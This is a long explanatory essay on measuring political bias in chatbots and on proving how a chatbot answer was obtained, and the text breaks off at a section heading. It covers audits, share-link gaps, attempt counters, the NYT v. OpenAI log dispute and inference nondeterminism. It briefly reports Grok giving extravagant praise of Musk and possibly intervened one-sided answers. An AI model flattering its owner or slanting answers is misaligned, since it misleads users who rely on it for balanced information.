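*Navigating the digital spectrum*, a September 2026 paper, warns against running a political questionnaire only once and shows how much the result can depend on details of the test. It gave the Political Compass test to eight open-weight models in 300 configurations each, varying the language, instructions, framing and order of the options, among other things. Changing only the language often shifted a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the test's 20-point axes.

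One larger artefact came from how the test assigns its points. A model that ignores the statements and always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. Researchers can cancel this out by reversing the options in half the runs. A model that answers without regard to content then lands in the centre, where a careless reader may mistake its score for a moderate position. The smallest model in the study, with about a billion parameters, landed there in this way. Its answers pointed left and right equally often, as expected from guessing.

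Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always pick its most likely option. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that in the larger models this mostly moved the instability elsewhere instead of removing it. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 55% and "disagree" 45%, and a harmless change of wording reverses the two figures. At temperature one, an auditor will see about 55 agreements in 100 runs with the first wording and about 45 with the second. At temperature zero, he will see 100 agreements with the first wording and 100 disagreements with the second. If he tried only the first wording, he would report that the model was perfectly consistent, even though its probabilities were almost evenly split.

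The effect was much stronger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models. Its size may differ for ChatGPT or Claude, because both families are open-weight and most of the measurements came from the probabilities of multiple-choice options, not from the paragraphs users normally read. Auditors also often can't set the temperature of those products. Even so, 100 identical answers to a single wording are no evidence that the chatbot would give the same answer to a paraphrase.

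### Recording the conditions and grading blind

An auditor should record the exact model name, every visible setting, the full text of any instructions and the date of each run. The date matters because a later change to the chatbot can make a sound audit look wrong. According to Brookings' *The politics of AI*, ChatGPT still refused to write the Trump poem in mid-April 2023 but would write it in early May.

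Some researchers ask chatbots the same questions repeatedly for months. A group at MIT collected about 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 American election. Chara Podimata, a member of the group, told Fortune (2025) that researchers should run similar studies for every future election.

Auditors need to record any instructions given to a model because these can change its answers substantially. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass test while playing 200,000 invented people. Even when the descriptions of these people had no political labels, the answers from models with at least 70 billion parameters spread over as much as 49% of the compass. If an auditor leaves a saved instruction switched on and doesn't report it, the results may reflect that instruction rather than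 the chatbot's default behavior.

Blind grading reduces the effect of graders' expectations about a model. A grader who knows that an answer came from Grok may find it right-wing, and may judge the same sentences more favorably if told they came from Claude. The auditor should remove model names, shuffle the answers, have a second person grade at least a sample, and publish how often the two graders agreed. AI graders are cheaper, but they have political leanings too. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge when training their own model to be more even-handed, then switched to GPT-5.5 for the evaluation so that their model couldn't do well merely by having learned what Gemini scores highly. GPT-5.5 therefore graded its own answers when they compared their model with other companies' models, but the ranking stayed the same with other judges.

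### The Washington Post's test

The best-known recent audit, published by the Washington Post in June 2026, adapted a method from researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. The Post replaced that panel with its own staff. According to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt*, a Hungarian report on the test, the Post asked more than two dozen questions with personalisation switched off, requested 30-word answers, and had journalists sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning or mixed.

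The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the six models and gives most of the results, and Business Today has the full split for Grok:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
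| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, and Arya, a model from the right-wing platform Gab, in 50%.

These percentages are consistent with 30 questions and one scored answer to each, so 80% means 24 answers. If the Post ran any question more than once, its percentages don't count the repeats separately. When only a limited number of answers can be collected, asking each question once is a sensible way to estimate an average over many questions, as the calculation above shows. But 30 questions is a small sample of those a voter might ask, and treating it as one gives an interval for GPT-5.5 of 63% to 90%. Gemini's result is far outside that interval, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

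Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reported that all the chatbots leaned left, including Grok. But Grok gave 12 left-leaning answers (40%) and 10 right-leaning ones (33%), and a model with no lean would produce a gap of at least two answers, in either direction, in 83% of such tests. The Post's figures are therefore almost no evidence that Grok leaned left, though they are good evidence that it was less one-sided than ChatGPT.

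Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's public views. The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had deliberately intervened in the model's output. This claim about intent rests on one topic out of 30, picked after the results were in.

### How much the Post's instructions mattered

The Post put its code and supplementary analysis on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and a critic used them to rerun the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The critic's post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, reports results close to the Post's under the original instructions. Then the critic removed the unusual conditions one after another:

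| Condition | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The 30-word limit left little room for a second side. The Post also told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the critic suspects that the word "essay" prompted them to argue for one side. The differences were within the margin of error, so this is only a guess, but an auditor could easily include such a word without thinking about it.

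The last row of the table deserves more suspicion than the others. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes questions such as whether America should conquer territory for resources. Most conservatives would also say no to that, so an answer arguing only against conquest is a poor sign of left-wing bias. The rule is reasonable and doesn't depend on the models' answers, but the critic chose it after the Post had published its results, and it has a large effect. The percentages fit five runs of each of the 30 questions, 19 of which met the rule. If so, the 11 excluded questions accounted for 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers. The critic also published the raw data, so readers can test other thresholds, such as 20%.

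Claude's 0% is also uncertain. If the 95 answers were independent, finding no one-sided ones would suggest a true rate below about 3%. But they were repeated answers to 19 questions, and if each question always gets the same kind of answer, the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

The grading rule changed the result even more than the choice of questions. A reader objected below the post that a model could mention both sides every time, always recommend the left-wing policy, and pass the Post's test as balanced. The critic had tried stricter rules on the same 95 GPT-5.5 answers:

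- 15.8% gave only left-leaning arguments.
- 21.1% failed to present right-leaning arguments substantively.
- 67.4% were at least somewhat left of centre overall, though only 10.5% were solidly left.
- 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left.

A defender of OpenAI could quote the first number and an opponent the last, and both would be reporting the same answers accurately. Together, the numbers suggest that GPT-5.5 leans left on contested American questions but usually presents the other side's view. An auditor who fixes the grading rule in advance can't pick whichever number suits him.

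The dispute is about whether 30-word answers to those questions represent what users get, not about the grading. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI judges the critic used, matched the Post's labels on 178 of 180 answers, so the Post's staff had applied their rule consistently.

Phan and colleagues used matched pairs to measure equal tone and framing, and scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.5% and GPT-5.5 at 38.0%, although the Post had found the two chatbots at opposite extremes. A chatbot can reliably include both sides in an answer and still criticise one party's heroes more harshly than the other's when asked. Anyone who claims that one chatbot is "the most neutral" therefore needs to say what kind of neutrality the auditor measured.

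### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

In October 2025 OpenAI published its own evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, ranging from emotionally provocative conservative wording through neutral to emotionally provocative liberal wording, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. OpenAI scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's charged language, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

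The range of wordings is the best part of the design because it shows when a problem appears. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, so a user who wants a damaging screenshot is more likely to get one by asking an angry question. Tech Edition's *OpenAI seeks to reduce political bias in ChatGPT responses* (2025) mentions topics from immigration to reproductive rights.

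OpenAI also applied its scoring to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But most people ask ChatGPT about other subjects, such as homework, recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. If one in a thousand did, it would be 10%. The estimate can show that political bias is a small part of ChatGPT's overall output, but it doesn't refute the claim that ChatGPT is often biased when the subject is politics.

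MRC Free Speech America (2025) objected that OpenAI had measured only those five faults, and that studies had still found overt bias in GPT-5. The first objection is fair, because all five concern how the chatbot treats the user and presents an issue. The test could therefore miss a model that was polite and thorough but got its facts wrong in one party's favour. MRC's own one-word questions could instead overstate bias, since they force the model to take a side.

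Anthropic's evaluation, published the following month, used 1,350 pairs of matched requests on 150 topics. In one pair, the first request was to argue that the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and the second was to argue the same for the Republican approach. A grader scored whether the model helped equally with both. eWeek's *Anthropic* puts GPT-5 at 89% on this measure and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. A second measure was how often an answer acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 46% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 28% of the time. A claim that "Claude acknowledges the other side" could therefore be very inaccurate if it doesn't name a version.

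Claude graded these answers, including its own. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. In some of the cases where the two graders disagreed, Claude marked a pair of answers as uneven and GPT-5 did not. Anthropic suggests that Claude gave more weight to whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation. Adding an AI grader from a rival company helps guard against a model favoring its own answers, though both graders could share a political lean.

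The audits differ most in what they let outsiders check:

| Audit | Prompts | Scored answers per prompt | Graders | Published material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 30 questions | One | Journalists | Code and supplementary analysis |
| The critic's rerun | The same 30, then 19 | Five, judging by the percentages | Two AI models, with manual checks | Code and all raw answers |
| OpenAI | About 500 | No repeats reported | An OpenAI model | Definitions, results and sample prompts |
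| Anthropic | 1,350 pairs | No repeats reported | Claude, with GPT-5 on a sample | Prompts, grading instructions and code |

Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in the outcome, so publication matters more for them than for a university. Phan and colleagues were able to use Anthropic's pairs on a model of their own. Outsiders can't do the same with OpenAI's full test and have to trust the company's summary of it. A critic can run a new test with the prompts alone, but needs the original answers to check the original test.

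### A judge who asked ten times

Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta gave one of the clearest public examples of repeating a chatbot query and saying so, though his question was about language rather than politics. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and the law allowed a longer sentence if he had "physically restrained" his victim. Newsom agreed with his colleagues that precedent settled the case, but wrote a separate opinion on whether chatbots could help judges find the ordinary meaning of such phrases.

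It worried Newsom that asking the same question again produced slightly different wording. He therefore asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase ten times each, and printed the prompt and the answers in an appendix. The 30 answers varied in length and detail but agreed that physical restraint involves limiting someone's movement by force, devices or other physical means. Newsom thought the small differences made the chatbots more credible, since people asked to define a phrase wouldn't all use the same words either.

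Judge Newsom reported all the answers he got, so readers could count how many agreed. Ten matching answers still leave room for exceptions, since a chatbot that gave a different definition a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of not giving it in ten runs. But his critics have mostly objected to a problem that more runs wouldn't fix. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' answers to interpretive questions depended heavily on how he phrased the prompt and which model he used. Newsom had used more than one model, but with the same phrasing each time.

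Other scholars objected that a chatbot's definition isn't a survey of how people use a phrase. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2025), by linguists and lawyers, argues that companies train chatbots to produce answers that users like, which may differ from ordinary usage. If so, all 30 answers could agree and still be wrong about what "physically restrained" means to most Americans, and Newsom would have had to survey Americans to find out.

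## Keeping records that show how an answer was obtained

Judge Newsom printed 30 chatbot answers in his appendix, and his readers had to trust that he hadn't collected more. Few people would doubt a federal judge, but most chatbot answers in political arguments come from strangers with something to gain. A record that the poster doesn't control would therefore be better evidence than the poster's word. It would have to show both that the answer is authentic and how the poster got it. Most existing records show only that it is authentic.

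### Screenshots, recordings and share links

A screenshot is barely better evidence than the poster's word, since he can edit the page before taking it. A screen recording is more convincing if it shows him opening a new chat, displaying his saved instructions, typing the question and reloading the page after the answer appears. But he could still have asked the question many times before he started recording, and a skilled forger can edit the video.

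A share link is much harder to fake, because the text comes from the provider's server. Readers should check that the address uses the chatgpt.com domain, a precaution from OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, since a forger could build a lookalike page elsewhere. A genuine link still leaves out much of what a checker needs:

| What a checker needs | What a ChatGPT share link offers |
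|---|---|
| Earlier turns | Included if the user shares the whole conversation, but he can share one response on its own |
| Discarded answers | Not on OpenAI's list of shared contents |
| Custom instructions | Hidden from viewers |
| Memory | No list of the memories that influenced the answer |
| Model version | Not on OpenAI's list for shared conversations |
| Permanence | The user can delete the link at any time |

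The user's custom instructions are the most serious gap in a shared link. Viewers don't see them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. A user could save the instruction "If I ask about Senator Smith, call her a traitor", ask an innocent question about her, and share the result. The link would be authentic and the visible prompt neutral, but the user would have written the insult. Memory can also influence answers, though less obviously. ChatGPT sometimes shows its user which past chats or saved details it used, but OpenAI leaves this list out of shared links and warns that it may not include everything that shaped the answer.

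The page's date and title can also mislead. The code of one shared page, ChatGPT's *Verify Claims* (2026), gives a publication time of 06:31 UTC on 13 September 2026, but that may be when the link was created, and the answer could be months older. In mid-2026 users could also rename a shared conversation, according to OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link*, so a heading such as "ChatGPT admits bias" could be the user's own wording and isn't evidence of what the chatbot said.

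A checker who receives a link to a shared conversation should save the conversation immediately, because deleting the original or the account also removes the link. If he continues the shared conversation in his own account, OpenAI creates a separate copy that survives the deletion. A link may fail to open for an innocent reason, since links from a company or university workspace work only for its members.

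### Public replies from the chatbot's own account

When someone tags Grok in a post on X, the reply appears under Grok's own account, with a timestamp and usually the question above it. This is strong evidence that Grok gave the answer, because the poster can't edit the reply and other users can see it. If the poster asks five times in public, other users can see all five attempts.

He can also rehearse privately in the Grok app and ask in public only once he has found a wording that gets the answer he wants. The app and the X account may have different instructions, so rehearsal doesn't guarantee the same answer, but it improves his chances. The company controls the account and can remove a reply, as seems to have happened with some of Grok's extravagant praise of Musk. An independent web archive can preserve a copy if somebody saves the page before the reply is removed.

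### Signatures and session proofs

A signed transcript would stay valid after the page was gone. The provider would use a secret key to compute a short code, the signature, from the conversation. Anyone could check the signature with a matching public key, and changing a single letter of the conversation would make the check fail. The provider couldn't later deny the answer unless it claimed that someone had stolen its key. OpenAI's guide to sharing describes no such signature.

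A user can get similar evidence without the provider's cooperation. When a browser loads a secure page, it and the website share secret keys that protect the data in transit. The user can't use those keys to prove to anyone else what the site sent, because he could have forged the message with them. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, solves this by splitting the browser's keys between the user and a second party, the notary. Their computers have to handle the encryption together, so the user can't forge a message alone. The notary then signs a statement that the website sent the data, without seeing the text unless the user reveals it.

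Readers then have to trust that the user and the notary didn't collude. A journalist can avoid this problem by taking the notary's role herself while the user reopens his conversation. He can black out parts of the data to protect his other chats, but this could also hide earlier turns, so she should insist on seeing the whole conversation.

Neither method shows how many times he tried. The provider's signature on the fortieth answer would be just as valid as on the first.

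### A record that includes the other attempts

A provider could settle most of the usual arguments by signing a fuller record:

| What the record contains | The objection it would answer |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, earlier turns and search results | "You cropped out the part where you pressed it." |
| Saved instructions and memory, or confirmation that both were off | "You told it to say that." |
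| The model version and the version of the company's hidden instructions | "That was a different model." |
| The time of the answer | "We had already fixed it by then." |
| The answer's position among all the answers to that prompt, with the others attached | "You kept the one you liked." |
| The provider's signature on everything | "You made it up." |

Suppose a critic of a governor asks a chatbot whether her housing plan has worked, and posts a signed answer that begins "No, it has failed". The record is marked "1 of 1", meaning he generated one answer and published it. If that count is complete, and he would have published any answer he got, then the post is 16 times as likely if the chatbot says this 80% of the time as it is if the chatbot says it 5% of the time, as calculated earlier.

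Now suppose the same words are marked "1 of 40" because he generated 40 answers and published one. That mark fits two very different cases. Most readers would assume that he kept generating answers until he got the one he wanted, and 39 failures followed by one success would suggest that the chatbot gives that answer only a few percent of the time. But a careful auditor who planned 40 runs, got the same verdict in 33 of them and published one would use the same mark, and his runs would put the rate somewhere between 68% and 91%.

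The record therefore needs to include the other 39 answers as well as their number. A mark that showed only the number would make the most thorough testers look like the worst cherry-pickers. The count should also keep rising after the user saves the record. Otherwise, he could get the answer he wants on the first try, save "1 of 1", and never mention the 39 contrary answers that followed.

### Getting round the counter

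A user can get around a counter that covers only one conversation by opening a new chat for every try, so that each answer is "1 of 1". If the provider counts by account instead, the user can switch to a second account or a friend's phone. He can also reword the question slightly, because a counter that treats "Has the housing plan worked?" and "Has the housing plan worked so far?" as different prompts will start again from one. A counter that groups similar questions may overcount an honest user's attempts, for example by including a question about another governor's plan.

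A counter that tracks how many times one person asks cannot detect a group that splits the attempts among its members. If 40 members of a campaign each ask once, and the chatbot gives the wanted answer 5% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them gets it. That member can publish a truthful, signed record of "1 of 1", and his account will look normal.

Still, counting by account would make cherry-picking harder. Someone who wants an answer that the chatbot gives 1% of the time, and a record showing only one attempt, would need 299 accounts or friends for a 95% chance of getting both. Today he needs fifty minutes of clicking. Readers can usually believe a high count, because it weakens the poster's own case, but a low count shows only that his account has no other recorded attempts.

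### What only the provider can count

The provider's log covers every account, so it contains much of what a single user's record lacks. An accused company could look up how often the accuser ran his prompt and count the answers everyone else got. If 12,400 people asked about the housing plan in one week and 620 of them were told it had failed, the rate of that answer was 5%. A checker with a new account can't measure this rate, because real users' saved memories and instructions affect it.

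No one can tell from the log what an accuser tried on a rival's chatbot, or whether 40 accounts belonged to a coordinated group, though a burst of identical questions would be a clue. Outsiders see only what the company decides to release, unless a court or regulator intervenes. The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI is the best available example of such intervention, though the disputed answers contained copied news articles, not political opinions.

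### From "tens of thousands of attempts" to 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached examples of an OpenAI model reproducing its articles. On 26 February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, as Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024) reported. OpenAI alleged that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get the examples. Both phrases appear in *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases.

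The Times replied two weeks later that it could get the articles by giving the model their first few words or sentences, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). This addressed the charge of trickery, but a simple prompt can still need many tries.

The number of attempts mattered to only part of the dispute. If a model without web access reproduces long passages of an article, it has almost certainly memorised them, however many attempts it took. But the Times also argued that ChatGPT competes with its journalism, and for that claim, it matters how often ordinary users get such passages.

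OpenAI presumably took its figure from its own records. In a July 2026 motion, the Times and the other news organisations in the case (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleged that OpenAI had searched logs from its programming interface for the Times's examples shortly after the suit began, and that it had destroyed virtually all such logs. If so, an independent recount may now be impossible. In its timeline, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI still accuses the Times of manipulating prompts but gives no number of attempts.

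To find out what answers ordinary users got, the news organisations asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, OpenAI offered 20 million and the plaintiffs accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' articles.

Wang (2025), the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. In December she refused to reconsider, noting that OpenAI had kept tens of billions of consumer logs, MediaPost reported. OpenAI (2025) appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, objecting that the logs were private conversations. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

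Wang reasoned that conversations without copied text were also relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers. They also matter statistically, because with only OpenAI's search results, the plaintiffs couldn't have counted the users who asked for an article and didn't get it, or checked whether the search had missed any copies. If a company released only the political conversations it considered relevant, its critics would have the same problem.

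### What the conversations showed

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. It also reports that the plaintiffs' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%.

Deliberate attempts produced more copying. By OpenAI's account, the plaintiffs' experts used over 250 million prompts, including some on models the public can't use, and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles in the lawsuit. OpenAI's expert used over 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content. When he submitted ordinary prompts about 710 articles, he found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. Someone could therefore have published real examples of copying that most users would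 never see.

But the tiny rate can also be misleading. OpenAI has kept more than ten billion conversations, and at 0.00012%, ten billion would contain about 12,000 cases of copying. The rate is an average over everything people ask ChatGPT, like OpenAI's estimate of political bias in its traffic. If only 2,000 of the 20 million conversations had included a request for the text of a news article, 24 copies would be 1.2% of those requests.

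The size of the sample would also limit a political investigation. If one conversation in a million concerned the governor's housing plan, a sample of 20 million would include only about 20, which a checker could run by hand in an afternoon. An investigator would do better to have the provider search the full log for conversations about the plan.

### The fight over the sample

The two sides also disagree about whether the sample is representative. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, it covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise customers' chats. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI replaced over a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that, as a result of these replacements, the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT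 retrieved news from the web.

They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee declared that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI had already built search tools and a set of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at all.

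OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the company told the court in August that it had neither broken an order to preserve logs nor misrepresented its ability to search them. The public version of the motion blacks out many passages about OpenAI's search tools, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

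In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs from before the company introduced a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The filter changed what later users saw, but the older logs contained what ChatGPT had produced without it. A critic would need similar evidence after a company claims to have fixed a biased answer.

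OpenAI used the figure of 24 again on 23 October, when it opposed the publishers' request for a partial ruling without a trial (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The publishers were still waiting for a decision on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). After almost three years, the case has produced a usable count but no ruling on what the count means. A dispute over a screenshot in an election campaign would be over in far less time.

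### What the records cost users

People ask chatbots about abortions, strikes and political parties they would not admit to supporting. If a provider keeps those conversations in case someone disputes an answer, hackers, hostile governments and divorce lawyers could also obtain them.

In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI fought the order and says it eventually restored users' control over their chats. In the later dispute about the 20 million conversations, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for privacy a pretext. Stein accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but, as Lee explains, thought that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting the use of the material protected them well enough.

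Removing identifying details can also make the records useless. OpenAI first delivered the sample with over 19 billion redactions, close to a thousand per conversation, and the plaintiffs quote Wang in their motion as calling the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. The problem would be worse in a political audit, because a tool that masks every personal name would also mask Trump and Harris, and the auditor could not compare the two.

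Temporary chats create a similar difficulty for an attempt counter. If the counter excludes them, a user can try prompts in temporary chats and then publish a screenshot from an ordinary one. If it includes them, the provider has to keep some trace of conversations that users expected to disappear. The provider could store only a coded fingerprint of each prompt instead of its text. But a small rewording would produce a new fingerprint, and anyone with access to the records could still test whether a person had asked a particular question.

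European data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive and often lets people have their data erased, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. A provider would struggle to justify keeping every political conversation indefinitely.

Public records also expose people. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI withdrew an option to make shared conversations visible to search engines because it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Users had to tick a box to turn it on, but some apparently still didn't realise what they were publishing. A detailed record of how a user got an answer should therefore stay private until he has seen everything in it and chosen to publish it.

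### Why the EU's logging rules don't fill the gap

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that supply or use such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties depend on what a system is for. The high-risk list includes systems intended to screen job applicants, assess credit, or influence elections or how people vote.

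Once these rules take effect, a chatbot that a party builds to win over voters would probably have to keep logs. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are general products, and answering political questions doesn't by itself make them high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the logging in Article 12 is meant for finding risks and monitoring how the system works, and the article doesn't specifically require a record of discarded answers. Regulators can demand the logs, but members of the public can't.

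Article 50 of the Act does require providers of ordinary chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI and to put a machine-readable mark on generated text. The mark might help show that a chatbot wrote a passage, but it wouldn't show how many other answers the user rejected.

### Letting someone else do the counting

If only the company holds the log, it can search for results that help its case and claim technical difficulty to avoid searches that wouldn't. The news organisations accuse OpenAI of doing this, and even an honest company can't easily disprove such an accusation. An independent auditor with access to the log could count the answers to a disputed question and publish only the totals, so no conversation would leave the company.

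The auditor would need a way to check that the log is complete. She could hold 100 conversations from ordinary accounts, keep copies, and later look for them in the log. If the company had dropped 5% of all conversations at random, she would have only a 0.6% chance of finding all 100. The test fails if the company can recognise her accounts, or if it removes only embarrassing answers and she didn't get any.

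She would also have to act quickly because, according to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps its logs searchable for about 30 days before deleting or compressing them. An official who wants to investigate an answer should ask the company within that period to preserve the relevant logs, and limit the request to the disputed question so that the company doesn't have to keep everyone's conversations.

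For many disputes, it would be enough to have a public tool that shows how often a model gives a particular answer, and this wouldn't use anyone's conversations. A reader who saw a suspicious answer would enter the prompt and the model version. The provider would run the prompt 500 times with default settings and publish all the answers. If the model's true rate of giving that answer were 5%, the measured rate would usually fall between 3% and 7%. Readers would know how typical the answer was under those settings, so it would hardly matter whether the poster had tried once or 40 times.

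For a lookup to work, the company would have to keep old versions of the model available, along with their hidden instructions. The lookup couldn't reproduce an answer that depended on the chatbot's stored memory of a user or on web pages that have since changed. The company might run the lookup on a more carefully tuned model than the one its customers use. An auditor could test for that by sending the same prompts from ordinary accounts and comparing the answer counts with the lookup's.

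## Making answers repeatable: what it would settle and what it would not

A company could also make its chatbot give the same answer whenever someone repeats a question under the same conditions. A reader who doubted a screenshot could then type the question once and compare the two texts. To make this possible, engineers have to deal with two sources of variation. The software deliberately picks words at random according to their probabilities, and those probabilities also vary very slightly, unintentionally, with how busy the company's servers are.

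### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next piece of text and so should give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by researcher Horace He at the American AI company Thinking Machines, traces the differences to rounding.

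Suppose a computer rounds every number to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds down to 1,000. It then loses the other 4 in the same way and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model does billions of additions for every token, and their order affects the last digits of the result.

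The order of the additions depends on how many requests a server is handling, because it processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each part of the chip can work through a whole sum alone. When it is small, the software may split a sum among several parts to keep them all busy, then combine the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, and so the rounding.

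Many engineers had blamed the chip, because it runs thousands of calculations in parallel and they may finish in a different order each time. He showed that this wasn't the main cause. When he repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last digit. A server that received the same batch of requests twice would also give the same answers twice, but users can't control which other requests are in the batch.

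A model's computation is *batch invariant* if it does not depend on how many other requests the server handles at the same time. Thinking Machines achieved this by rewriting the relevant calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order. The company then sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. With the ordinary code, the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. With the batch-invariant code, all 1,000 answers were the same.

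The 80 distinct answers differed less than a reader might assume, because Thinking Machines counted answers as different whenever their wording differed, even if they made the same claims. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 went on to say that the physicist was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City", both of which are true. Someone who wanted the rarer wording would have needed about 370 runs for a 95% chance of getting it.

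Rounding can change which word a model picks only when two candidates are almost tied. *BlockLock* (2026) illustrates how a change in other people's requests can change the result of a near-tie even when the user's own request stays the same. If a model gives "Yes" 60% and "No" 40%, no plausible rounding error will reverse their order. Most of the political variation described earlier therefore comes from sampling.

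Reasoning models are more exposed, because they may write thousands of words before the visible answer, and a small early difference can change everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, measured this in a small DeepSeek reasoning model that always picked its most likely token. The model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. Those figures reflect changes in the number and type of chips as well as the batch size, so they probably overstate the effect of an ordinary change in traffic. They also measure accuracy, not political opinions. But the problem is relevant to current products. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users of that model can't turn its reasoning off.

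The paper's remedy, LayerCast, stores the model in a compact 16-bit format but does all the calculations in a 32-bit one. The added precision makes rounding errors smaller, so fewer near-ties should flip.

A seed doesn't solve the rounding problem either. *CoRun* (2026) notes that a model can produce different text even with the same prompt, settings and seed. Suppose the seed fixes a draw of 45.003, and the boundary between "The" and "Yes" is at 45. If rounding moves the boundary to 45.005, the word changes. If, hypothetically, rounding had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing each token, about 10% of 1,000-token answers would differ somewhere.

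### What exact repetition costs

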